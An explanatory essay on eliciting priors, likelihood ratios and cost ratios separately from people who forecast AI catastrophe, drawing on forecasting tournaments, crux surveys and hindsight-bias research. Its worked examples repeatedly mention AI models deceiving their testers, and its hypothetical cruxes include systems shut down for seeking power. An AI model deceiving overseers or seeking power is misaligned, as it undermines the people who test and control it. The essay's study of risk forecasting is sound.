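# Eliciting priors, likelihood ratios and utilities separately from people who forecast AI risk

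## What a single probability of AI catastrophe combines

People who forecast AI risk often state their view as one number, the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, informally called p(doom). "Existential catastrophe" usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three such numbers from researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, unless regulation or a coordinated slowdown intervenes.

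These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and Williams's applies only to a world without regulation. Some people are also unsure of their own number. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematicians put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, while one group said that too little is known for any estimate.

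Researchers who study such forecasts deal with the first problem by fixing an "ultimate question" (U), the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by a stated date. Even then, a single probability of U combines the forecaster's starting belief with the weight of everything they have seen since. What they recommend doing about the risk also depends on a separate judgment of how bad it would be to ignore a real danger compared with acting against a false one. Decision theorists call such valuations of outcomes utilities.

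Eliciting these parts separately has practical uses. A legislator whose adviser puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and opposes regulation would like to know whether the adviser thinks the danger is small or the regulation burdensome. A laboratory about to publish a worrying test result might ask whose mind the result would change, and by how much.

### Two routes to 10%

A forecaster's *prior* is the probability they give U before considering a specified body of evidence, and their *current credence* is the probability they give it now, based on all their evidence. The *likelihood ratio* connects the two, and is the probability of the evidence if U is true divided by its probability if U is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of U, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

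Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on U are p/(1 − p), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. For evidence E, the rule gives the probability of U as P(E | U) × P(U) / P(E), and the probability of not-U as P(E | not-U) × P(not-U) / P(E). Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves a single multiplication:

odds on U after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds on U before the evidence

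Take two invented forecasters, Ruth and Tomas, who both say 10%.

| | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 30% |
| Prior odds | 1/99 | 3/7 |
| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | 11 | 7/27 (about 0.26) |
| Odds now | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Current credence | 10% | 10% |

Ruth might have started out thinking AI catastrophe was far-fetched, then watched AI models deceive their testers. Tomas might have started out assuming that anything more intelligent than humans would probably displace them, then watched millions of people use ever stronger systems for several years without disaster. Both could have seen the same evidence, because the deceptions and the absence of disaster occurred over the same few years. They could still disagree about which of the two would be more likely if a catastrophe were coming.

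Ruth and Tomas would stop agreeing if the evidence changed. If a second, independent body of evidence of the same kind arrived, and each gave it the likelihood ratio they gave the first, Ruth's odds would go from 1/9 to 11/9, or 55%, and Tomas's to 7/243, or 2.8%. If the original evidence instead turned out to be worthless, Ruth would return to 1% and Tomas to 30%, so a critic who discredited it to reassure them both would alarm Tomas.

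The two histories are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where the multiplication becomes addition. Ruth's log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), start at −4.60 and rise by 2.40, while Tomas's start at −0.85 and fall by 1.35. Both end at −2.20. Tomas moved further in percentage points (20 against Ruth's 9), but Ruth's evidence was stronger. Percentage points understate updates that start from a small probability, and nearly everyone once gave AI catastrophe a small probability.

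Adding up evidence this way works only when the items are independent, meaning that once we know whether U is true, one item does not help predict another. Much evidence about AI is not independent in this sense. For example, two reports of deceptive behaviour in models from the same laboratory overlap heavily, so a forecaster who counted both at full strength would count the overlap twice.

A forecaster can reach 10% from any prior above 0% and below 100%, given the right likelihood ratio, so the 10% alone doesn't rule out any of those priors.

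### Two senses of "prior"

In conversation, people also use "prior" for whatever they believed when the conversation began, which is their current credence. This usage is acceptable because a prior is always relative to some evidence. Ruth's 10% is her prior with respect to tomorrow's news and her posterior with respect to yesterday's. Readers go wrong when they mistake one kind of belief for the other.

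Describing forecasts as "starting points" makes it easy to mistake them for priors. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), says that in policy debates it is hard to find people who say "I'm starting from this belief", and that published forecasts supply a reference point. They do give a debate somewhere to start, but the experts and experienced forecasters who made them had already updated on whatever they knew about AI.

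Surveys of researchers also collect current credences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It did not ask them to set aside what they had learned, so anyone who calls their median answer "the prior of AI researchers" is using "prior" in its conversational sense.

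If an analyst mistook Ruth's 10% for her belief before she saw the evidence of deceptive models, and then applied that evidence with its likelihood ratio of 11, the analyst would arrive at 55% by counting the same evidence twice. Avoiding this error requires knowing Ruth's earlier belief, which is difficult to recover because she cannot unlearn what she knows.

### When 10% is enough to act

Suppose there are two options, to act against the danger or to ignore it. Let M be the loss from ignoring a real danger and F the loss from acting against a false one, and count the other two cases (acting against a real danger, ignoring a false one) as zero. For a person whose probability of U is p, the expected losses are

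ignoring: p × M

acting: (1 − p) × F

Acting has the lower expected loss when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently, when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed F/M. If k is the *loss ratio* M/F, the condition becomes p > 1/(1 + k), where 1/(1 + k) is the *action threshold*.

Suppose Ruth has a cost ratio of 99 and Tomas has one of 4. Ruth's threshold is then 1/100, or 1%, and Tomas's is 1/5, or 20%. Both still put the probability at 10%. If we set the loss from a needless precaution at 1, Ruth expects to lose 9.9 by ignoring the danger and 0.9 by acting, so she should act. Tomas expects to lose 0.4 by ignoring it and the same 0.9 by acting, so he should not. They could argue about the evidence for months without discussing their cost ratios, which are the source of their disagreement. The ratios are also unrelated to how each of them arrived at 10%. If they swapped ratios, Tomas should act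 and Ruth should not.

A cost ratio depends on both the person and the measure. F is very different for a month's delay to one product than for a worldwide ban on large training runs. M also shrinks if the measure might fail. If Ruth comes to think that the precaution would avert only a tenth of the loss, her ratio falls from 99 to 9.9 and her threshold rises to about 9%, which leaves her barely in favour at 10%. Whether a precaution works is a question of fact, so a cost ratio stated without explanation may reflect beliefs as well as values.

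A forecaster can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still strongly favour acting to prevent it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a participant from their sceptical group who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both "easily cross the threshold". If this person would act at 1%, their cost ratio for that outcome is at least 99.

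### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The best-known measurement of how far informed people disagree about AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, biological risk and nuclear weapons. Others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The medians were 12% and 2.13% for AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

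Four months of discussion, with money offered for persuasive arguments, hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the result "would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents", but less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. They may well be right, but the lack of movement does not establish this by itself, because two perfect Bayesians with different priors who had both already seen all the evidence would not change their forecasts either.

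In odds, 3% is about eight times 0.38%. If the median expert and the median superforecaster started with the same prior, the expert must have read the total evidence as about eight times more favourable to U. If they read the evidence identically, the expert's prior odds must have been about eight times higher. Any combination of the two differences that multiplies to about eight fits equally well, including one in which superforecasters started out more worried than experts and found the evidence reassuring. Rosenberg and colleagues report both kinds of difference from a follow-up project in 2023, in which the worried and sceptical groups reasoned from different starting points and gave different weight to theoretical arguments.

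The medians also don't determine what either group would want done. A precaution meets the threshold at a probability of 3% if the cost ratio is above about 32, and at 0.38% only if the ratio is above about 262. In the tournament, both groups still treated AI as a priority for additional resources.

It also matters whose median this is. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Those experts may differ from the others in their priors or in the evidence they have seen, and we can't tell which from the median.

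The nearest recent successor comes from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises the May and June 2026 wave, in which the question was again whether AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% probability by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

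The 10% is conditional on rapid progress, whereas the 12% of 2022 was unconditional and came from a different panel, so the lower number does not show that experts have become less worried. An expert who accepted both of the new medians, and who thought that progress would be either slow or rapid with equal probability, would give an unconditional 6%. One who was almost sure of rapid progress would give nearly 10%. Two experts can therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of future is and still publish different headline numbers. A median also does not show the spread of forecasts around it. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between individuals and about half to each individual's own uncertainty.

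In September 2026, AI Impacts published newer figures from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. For a single person, a move from 5% to 10% would imply new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. But AI Impacts did not survey the same set of people in both rounds, and only about one in ten of those invited to the later round replied. The mean rose much less, to 18.3% from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also notes that the three wordings used in 2023 had already produced medians of either 5% or 10%. Researchers may have learned something alarming during 2024, or the later sample may have contained more people who were already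 at 10%.

Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions that have resolved showed almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so it gives little indication of which group to believe. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

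We can't work out how the surprise over the Olympiad should change a superforecaster's forecast of 0.38% from that number alone. If a gold medal by 2025 was equally probable in worlds that end well and worlds that end in catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay the same. If the medal was three times as probable in worlds that end in catastrophe, the forecast should rise to about 1.1%.

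## Which answers determine a forecaster's prior and likelihood ratios

A component of a forecaster's view is *identifiable* if only one value fits the forecaster's answers. Each answer supplies one equation, so to make the components identifiable, a questionnaire needs at least as many independent equations as there are unknown numbers.

A lone p(doom) supplies one equation for two unknowns. On the logarithmic scale it gives only their sum:

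log odds now = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

For a forecaster who answers 10%, the sum is −2.20. The pairs of components with this sum form a straight line on a graph with one component on each axis. Ruth and Tomas are at different points on this line, and the answer of 10% is equally consistent with every point on it.

Statisticians call such a line a ridge. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) warns that identification "is not so clearly defined", and that in the broadest sense a Bayesian model is identified whenever its posterior distribution is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. By that standard, an analyst could extract a prior from a single p(doom) by first guessing which priors forecasters tend to have, but that guess would determine where on the ridge the result fell. The analyst would have to ask the forecaster a different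 question, because repeating the same one would not help.

### Three answers about one crux

Researchers usually ask about a *crux* (C), a nearer event whose outcome would change the forecaster's probability of U. P(U | C) is the probability of U if C happens. U and C may each happen or not, which gives four possible futures, and a forecaster's *joint distribution* is the list of probabilities they give to the four. Since these must add up to 100%, three well-chosen answers are enough to determine all four.

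Suppose a forecaster says that P(U) is 10%, P(C) is 20% and P(U | C) is 30%. The probability that both events happen is 30% of 20%, or 6%. Subtraction then gives 4% for U without C, 14% for C without U, and 76% for neither.

| | C | not-C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| not-U | 14% | 76% | 90% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The table contains several probabilities that the forecaster never stated:

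P(U | not-C) = 4/80 = 5%

P(C | U) = 6/10 = 60%

P(C | not-U) = 14/90 = 15.6%

The likelihood ratio for C is 60% divided by 15.6%, or 3.86. For not-C it is 40% divided by 84.4%, or 0.47. The 10% is the forecaster's current credence, and is a prior only relative to the crux.

Dividing the odds on U given C (3/7) by the current odds (1/9) is a quicker way to get the ratio for C, and again gives 3.86. This calculation doesn't use P(C), so a researcher who only wants to know how much bad news would worry a forecaster doesn't need to ask for it. To find out how much the absence of bad news would reassure the forecaster, the researcher has to ask for either P(C) or P(U | not-C).

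Some sets of three answers don't determine the forecaster's prior and likelihood ratios. If the forecaster gave P(C), P(U | C) and P(U and C), the last answer would be the product of the other two, and P(U) could lie anywhere from 6% to 86%.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, put these three questions to eight superforecasters sceptical of AI risk and eleven experts, nearly all of whom were worried about it. U was human extinction caused by AI by 2100. One crux was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing a substantial number of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. One superforecaster gave U a probability of 0.1% and a "yes" on the crux 0.5%, and said that a "yes" would raise the probability of U to 10%.

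Those answers imply that P(C | U) is 50% and P(C | not-U) is about 0.45%, a likelihood ratio of 111. This person thinks that half of the futures in which AI causes extinction include a mass lockout of this kind by 2030. If 2030 passes without one, their probability of extinction should halve. They may not have noticed that their answers implied this.

The derivation works for one person's answers but can fail for a group's averages. On the same crux, the superforecasters' average P(C) was 16%, and on average they said the crux would multiply P(U) by 13.4. No one could coherently hold both views, because P(C) times P(U | C) can't exceed P(U), so someone who gives the crux 16% can multiply P(U) by 6.25 at most. The averages exceed this limit even if all eight people's answers respected it, because the superforecaster with the hundredfold increase dominates the average multiplier but hardly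 affects the average P(C).

### A fourth answer as a test

The three answers, P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), rarely contradict one another, so mistakes are hard to spot. The survey software that McCaslin and colleagues used checked that P(U) was greater than P(U | C) × P(C), and asked respondents to revise their answers if it was not. When P(U) is 10% and P(C) is 20%, any P(U | C) below 50% passes. A forecaster who meant 30% but typed 3% would get no warning, and the likelihood ratio for C would be 0.28 instead of 3.86, making an alarming event look reassuring.

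The researcher could catch this with a fourth question, asking for P(U | not-C), which the table already gives as 5%. A forecaster who answers 8% has contradicted themselves, because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 8% is 12.4%, and they said P(U) was 10%. Asking for P(C | U) instead would work equally well, and the consistent answer would be 60%.

Econometricians call a system with more equations than unknowns *over-identified*. One surplus equation can show that a forecaster's answers conflict, but not which answer is wrong. If the 8% is wrong, the likelihood ratio for C is still 3.86, but if P(U | C) is wrong and should have been 18%, the ratio is about 2.

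The test also assumes that the forecaster's beliefs stayed the same throughout. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes someone who first puts U at 10%, then considers a crux and gives answers that together imply 13%. Molly counts the change as a gain because thinking about the crux helped the person work out what they believed. She may be right, but then the 10% and the 13% are beliefs from two different moments, and we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the person changed their mind or made a mistake.

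Molly scores how informative a crux is with a formula that uses all four answers and doesn't require them to be consistent. She reasons that if considering a crux changed someone's mind about U, the crux must be informative. But this combines the effect of thinking about C with the effect of learning how C turns out. Someone who starts with a 10% probability of U, then gives 13% both for C and for not-C, would get a positive score even though the outcome of C doesn't change their forecast.

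### Several cruxes and the problem of overlap

Each additional yes-or-no crux doubles the number of possible futures, so a joint forecast of *n* cruxes and U has 2^(n+1) − 1 free numbers.

The count is far smaller if the cruxes are *conditionally independent*, meaning that one does not help predict another once we know whether U is true. A forecaster's view then consists of 2n + 1 numbers: P(U), and both P(C | U) and P(C | not-U) for each of the n cruxes.

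| Cruxes | Free numbers in general | Free numbers if conditionally independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 31 | 9 |
| 5 | 63 | 11 |
| 13 | 16,383 | 27 |

The last row corresponds to the main survey of McCaslin and colleagues, which covered thirteen cruxes. Each superforecaster who completed it gave 27 answers: P(U) and two answers per crux. That is exactly enough if the superforecaster regards the cruxes as conditionally independent. Without any assumptions, 16,356 more answers would be needed.

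Conditional independence is hard to believe for many cruxes about AI. For example, a single incident could lead to a "yes" on two of the questions in that survey: whether developers would shut down an expensive system because it had sought power, and whether experts would conclude after a costly incident that a leading laboratory's system had behaved deceptively.

Suppose our forecaster at 10% considers two events. In event C, a developer shuts down a system for seeking power. The probabilities are the same as before, so the likelihood ratio is 3.86. In event D, an official inquiry confirms the developer's account. D can happen only if C does, and it then has a 90% chance whether or not U is true. P(D | U) is therefore 90% of 60%, or 54%, and P(D | not-U) is 90% of 15.6%, or 14%. The likelihood ratio for D is also 3.86.

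Anyone who already knows about C learns nothing about U from D, so the correct figure is 30%. Multiplying the two ratios gives 14.9, which would wrongly take the forecaster from 10% to 62%. The researcher has to ask for P(U | C and D) to find this error, because the forecaster's separate answers about C and D are both correct. A forecaster who answers 30% regards D as redundant, and one who answers 62% regards the two events as separate evidence.

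Multiplying two events' likelihood ratios can also give too low a figure, when one event is stronger evidence if the other has also happened. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the combined value of two conditions could be "additive, synergistic, or antagonistic", and that we can't tell which without information about how the conditions are related.

The relationship between two questions may also differ from one forecaster to another. Molly imagines two people, Arjun and Bernice, considering the same pair. Arjun treats them as nearly one question because he thinks both depend on how competent institutions are, while Bernice sees a separate cause behind each. Nine numbers might be enough to describe Bernice's view of four cruxes but not Arjun's. A researcher can't know which case applies without asking about combinations.

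McCaslin and colleagues asked about combinations of four cruxes in a follow-up survey that seven superforecasters completed. Four yes-or-no cruxes make sixteen scenarios. Each person gave a probability for every scenario (fifteen free numbers, since the sixteen add up to 100%) and a probability of U within each scenario (sixteen more). These are the 31 numbers that the general case requires, so the researchers could calculate each person's likelihood ratio for any combination of the four cruxes.

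On average, the superforecasters' probability of U rose to 10.7 times its starting level in the scenario where all four cruxes turned out badly. In the earlier surveys, the average multiples for the same cruxes taken singly were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4, whose product is about 1,400. The large gap suggests that the cruxes overlap heavily, but the comparison is rough. The surveys were months apart, and the average P(U) rose from 0.25% to 0.94% in between. The single-crux figures are also averages of individual multiples, which one extreme respondent can inflate, whereas the combined figure comes from averaged probabilities. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that a mass lockout alone raises P(U) by a larger multiple than a mass lockout together with three other bad outcomes, which is hard to believe.

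The follow-up survey was also a poor test of coherence. Each respondent worked from a document containing their earlier answers, and the researchers showed them the P(U) that their scenarios implied. This helps people give consistent numbers, but a surplus answer tests coherence only if the forecaster hasn't adjusted it to match the others. Two of the seven respondents revised their P(U), one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not say whether recent events or the exercise itself had led to the revisions.

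### What perfect answers leave open

Suppose Ruth and Tomas answer every question about future cruxes coherently and identically. For the first crux, for example, both say 10%, 20% and 30%. We then know how each would respond to any combination of these events, but we still can't tell that Ruth started at 1% and Tomas at 30%.

This is because the joint distribution covers only events whose outcome the forecaster doesn't yet know. Ruth is already certain that AI models have deceived their testers, so her probability of U given that fact is the same as her probability of U, 10%, and asking for it yields nothing new. Adding more cruxes adds rows and columns to the table, but none of them contains what she believed before she learned this.

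An analyst could get around this by assuming that Ruth would treat new evidence as she treated the old. Suppose she says that a second body of evidence just like the first would take her from 10% to 55%. That implies a likelihood ratio of 11, and dividing her present odds by 11 gives a prior of 1%. But the second body of evidence might move her less because it partly repeats the first. If it would take her only to 25%, the ratio is 3, and the analyst would infer a prior of 3.6%, more than three times too high, even though she answered honestly.

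Even if we had a reliable record that Ruth once put the probability at 1%, we would know only that everything she has learned since adds 2.40 to her log odds. We could not work out how much of this came from the deceptive models, how much from the speed of technical progress and how much from a colleague who changed his mind, because many combinations of three weights add up to the same total.

When pieces of evidence overlap, there may be no correct way to divide the update between them. In the example of the shutdown and the inquiry, a forecaster will give all the weight to whichever they hear about first and none to the other, and will end up at 30% either way. Anyone who asks "how much did the inquiry affect your view?" therefore needs to specify what the forecaster is assumed to know already.

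### How perception researchers separate the two

Psychologists who study perception face a similar problem. They often model a person judging a duration or speed as combining a prior (which durations or speeds are common) with a likelihood (what the noisy sensory signal indicates), then giving the response with the lowest expected loss. The researchers observe only the responses and try to infer the prior, likelihood and losses from them.

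*A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) shows why a person's responses may not determine their prior and likelihoods. The best response depends only on the product of prior, likelihood and loss. When someone estimates a duration, for example, doubling the prior for one duration and halving its likelihood for a given signal leaves the product unchanged, so the response is the same. A change in the loss function can hide a change in the prior in the same way, so choices alone may not be enough to infer beliefs.

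They then tested how serious the problem is in particular experiments, using idealised observers whose priors they had set themselves. In one task, the observer sees a time interval of about half a second to just over a second and reproduces it. With 500 trials in each of two ranges of duration, the method recovered the priors rather poorly, mainly because it could not reliably distinguish sensory noise from noise in the hand movement. Running twice as many trials in only one of the ranges barely helped, but treating the movement noise as already known from a separate experiment made recovery quite reliable. In a second task, which involved judging speed, recovery was fairly good from the start. Experiments can therefore sometimes recover the components even though the formula allows endless combinations of them, provided the researcher can justify some restrictions on their form.

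*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports the same kind of trade-off between how uncertain a person's prior is and how noisy their senses are. Fixing either one at its true value made the estimates considerably more accurate.

*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) contains the most general results. It proves that responses identify both the prior and how precisely the senses encode each stimulus, provided that sensory noise is small and the loss function is known and belongs to a standard family. If the loss function is unknown and the noise is the same on every trial, different pairs of prior and loss function can explain the data equally well. Varying the noise, for example by showing an image for longer or shorter times, usually makes all the model's components identifiable. The experimenter needs to know only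 that the noise differs between conditions, not how large it is in each.

Forecasters of AI risk are in some ways easier to study, because they can state their probabilities instead of revealing them through behaviour. They are also harder to study, because an experimenter can't vary the strength of their evidence. The same image can be shown a thousand times at different levels of clarity, but nobody can show Ruth the past decade of AI research again in a weaker form. The nearest equivalent to measuring the movement noise separately is a dated forecast she made before the evidence arrived. If she gave U a probability of 1% in 2015 and gives the same U 10% now, the likelihood ratio of everything she learned in between is 11.

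## Asking for a prior from someone who already knows the evidence

Most people who forecast AI risk today never wrote down a probability before modern AI systems appeared, so a researcher who wants their prior has to ask for it now. By 2026 these forecasters have used the systems and read about the systems' failures, and they can't forget this when they answer.

### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the *problem of old evidence*. Clark Glymour raised it in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), using the orbit of Mercury as an example. Astronomers already knew that the orbit shifts slightly over time when Einstein found that general relativity explained the shift. He took this as powerful support for his theory. Bayes' rule seems to imply that it was no support, because if a person is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1, and P(H | E) equals P(H)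 for any hypothesis H.

Ruth has the same problem with the evidence that AI models deceived their testers. Because she already knows about the deceptions, she now assigns them a probability of 100% whether U is true or false, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. To get the ratio of 11 that took her from 1% to 10%, we have to evaluate the evidence from a different set of beliefs. Philosophers disagree about which set to use, and each proposal suggests a different interview question.

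Colin Howson defended using as a prior the beliefs a person would have if they lacked the evidence. An interviewer would ask, "What probability would you give U if you didn't know that AI models had deceived their testers?" Meacham objects in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that there are several ways to evaluate such a counterfactual. Ruth might imagine a world where models never deceived anyone, which would be reassuring, or one where they did and she never heard about it. Meacham also repeats Patrick Maher's example of an author who knows her work is popular and considers this a sign that it is important. If she didn't know it was popular, she wouldn't think popularity showed anything, so the counterfactual wrongly implies that popularity is no evidence for her. Similarly, a forecaster who became interested in AI because of the deceptions might have had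 no opinion about what deception shows if they had never heard of them.

Another proposal is to use the beliefs the person held before learning the evidence. The interviewer would ask, "What probability did you give U before you heard about this?" Some forecasters have no such belief to report, because they first thought about AI catastrophe after hearing the evidence. Recording their answer as 0% would be a mistake, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Meacham describes an alternative in which a person has no probability for a new theory until they encounter it, and then expands the set of possibilities they consider.

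Meacham favours replacing past beliefs with an *ur-prior*, a function that encodes how a person should respond to any body of evidence. He distinguishes three ways to understand it:

- If an ur-prior is the person's initial credences, the interviewer has to ask about a time before the person had any relevant evidence, which hardly anyone could remember.
- If it is any function that fits the person's credences and evidence over time, the interviewer can try to calculate it from other answers.
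- If it represents the person's standards for judging evidence, the interviewer can ask, "What probability should someone give U if they knew only what the public knew about AI in 2010?"

Meacham finds the last reading the most promising, provided the standards meet further requirements of rationality. It also has a practical advantage, because Ruth can answer the question about 2010 without remembering anything or imagining a different life. But her answer will be her 2026 judgment of what was reasonable in 2010, which may differ from what she thought at the time.

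Garber (1983) suggested that Einstein learned something new about his theory, that it implied the orbit astronomers had already observed. Bayesians usually assume that a rational person knows all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Garber relaxed this assumption, so that discovering an implication can raise the probability of a theory. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) extended the idea to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. An interviewer following them would ask, "How much did your view change when you realised that the arguments for AI risk explain these deceptions?"

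This approach remains disputed. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of Garber's kind can work, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* calls the newer versions "either unsound or under-motivated". Even if the approach works, the question measures the effect of connecting an argument with known facts, so even with a perfect answer, we wouldn't know what the forecaster believed before learning those facts.

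### What would you have said in 2015?

Asking a forecaster what they would have said at a past date is harder than it sounds, because people who know how things turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe this as an "inability to recapture the feeling of uncertainty that preceded an event", and count more than 800 papers that discuss it.

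Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, gave students short descriptions of events such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description, and others also read a sentence stating one of four possible outcomes as fact. All of them then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description. In one group of students, those told no outcome gave a British victory 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students told no outcome. Over all the events and outcomes, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average and roughly doubled the odds.

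In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They overestimated what they would have known. An interviewer who asks a forecaster to imagine being back in 2015 is making a similar request.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate bias, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The database classes the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Other work suggests that people can partly set aside what they know. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85% in hindsight, but lowered this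 to 49.22% when asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Some of the bias may come from how people understand the question, and an interviewer can reduce it by saying which knowledge to leave out. The bias may also be smaller among experienced forecasters. *Hindsight bias* (Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage, 2003) cites a 1991 meta-analysis that found less bias in people with more experience of the task.

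AI forecasting differs from these experiments because nobody knows yet whether U is true. Forecasters have learned only related facts, such as how capable the models became, but that may be enough to distort their memories. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people misremembered their estimates of a quantity after learning only the true values for other objects in the same domain.

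Feeling surprised doesn't prevent hindsight bias either. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them than before, yet their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened. A forecaster who says "I never saw this coming" may sincerely remember having been more worried than they were.

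If Ruth's probability in 2015 was 1% but she now remembers it as 3%, the likelihood ratio we infer for everything she has learned since falls from 11 to 3.6, so the evidence seems weaker than it was. A forecaster who likes to describe a dramatic change of mind could instead remember too low a prior, which would make the evidence seem too strong.

### Imagining one piece of evidence away

An interviewer can instead ask the forecaster to remove a single piece of evidence and keep everything else. The forecaster then doesn't have to reconstruct a whole past state of mind, but the method goes wrong when pieces of evidence overlap.

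In the earlier example of the shutdown and the inquiry, the forecaster stays at 30% if she disregards what she learned from just one of them, because she still knows from the other that the shutdown happened. An interviewer who removed one item at a time would conclude that neither had any effect. If she disregards both, she returns to 10%.

The interviewer therefore needs to ask the forecaster to set aside related pieces of evidence together, and say which evidence remains. The reason the evidence is missing also matters, because it can itself be evidence. If Ruth imagines discovering that a laboratory fabricated its reports of deceptive models, she can no longer count the reports as evidence, but she also learns something alarming about the laboratory.

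She may also find it hard to judge the remaining evidence as she would have if she had never learned of the deceptions. Fischhoff asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each sentence of the Gurka story was to the outcome. One sentence said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told of a British victory gave it 5.78 on average, those told of a Gurka victory 4.11, and those told nothing 4.28. Learning one fact had changed how much weight they gave to another. Similarly, the deceptions may be the only reason Ruth began to take theoretical arguments seriously, and imagining them away may not restore her earlier scepticism.

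### Dividing out the evidence

The last way to avoid relying on memory is to ask the forecaster for a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, then calculate the prior odds by dividing their current odds by the product of those ratios.

Suppose Ruth gives a ratio of 4 for the deceptive models, 5.5 for the speed of technical progress and 0.5 for the years without a disaster. These multiply to 11, which gives the correct prior of 1%.

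If a stated ratio is too high by some factor, the calculated prior odds will be too low by the same factor, and vice versa. If Ruth says 8 for the deceptive models when her real ratio was 4, the calculated prior falls to 0.5%. Errors also accumulate as she lists more evidence. The table shows the effect on a true prior of 1% if each ratio is typically wrong by a factor of two. When the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range shown should contain the calculated prior about two-thirds of the time.

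| Ratios stated | Calculated prior if all err in the same direction | Calculated prior if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% or 2% | 0.5% to 2% |
| 3 | 0.13% or 7.5% | 0.3% to 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.001% or 91% | 0.11% to 8.3% |

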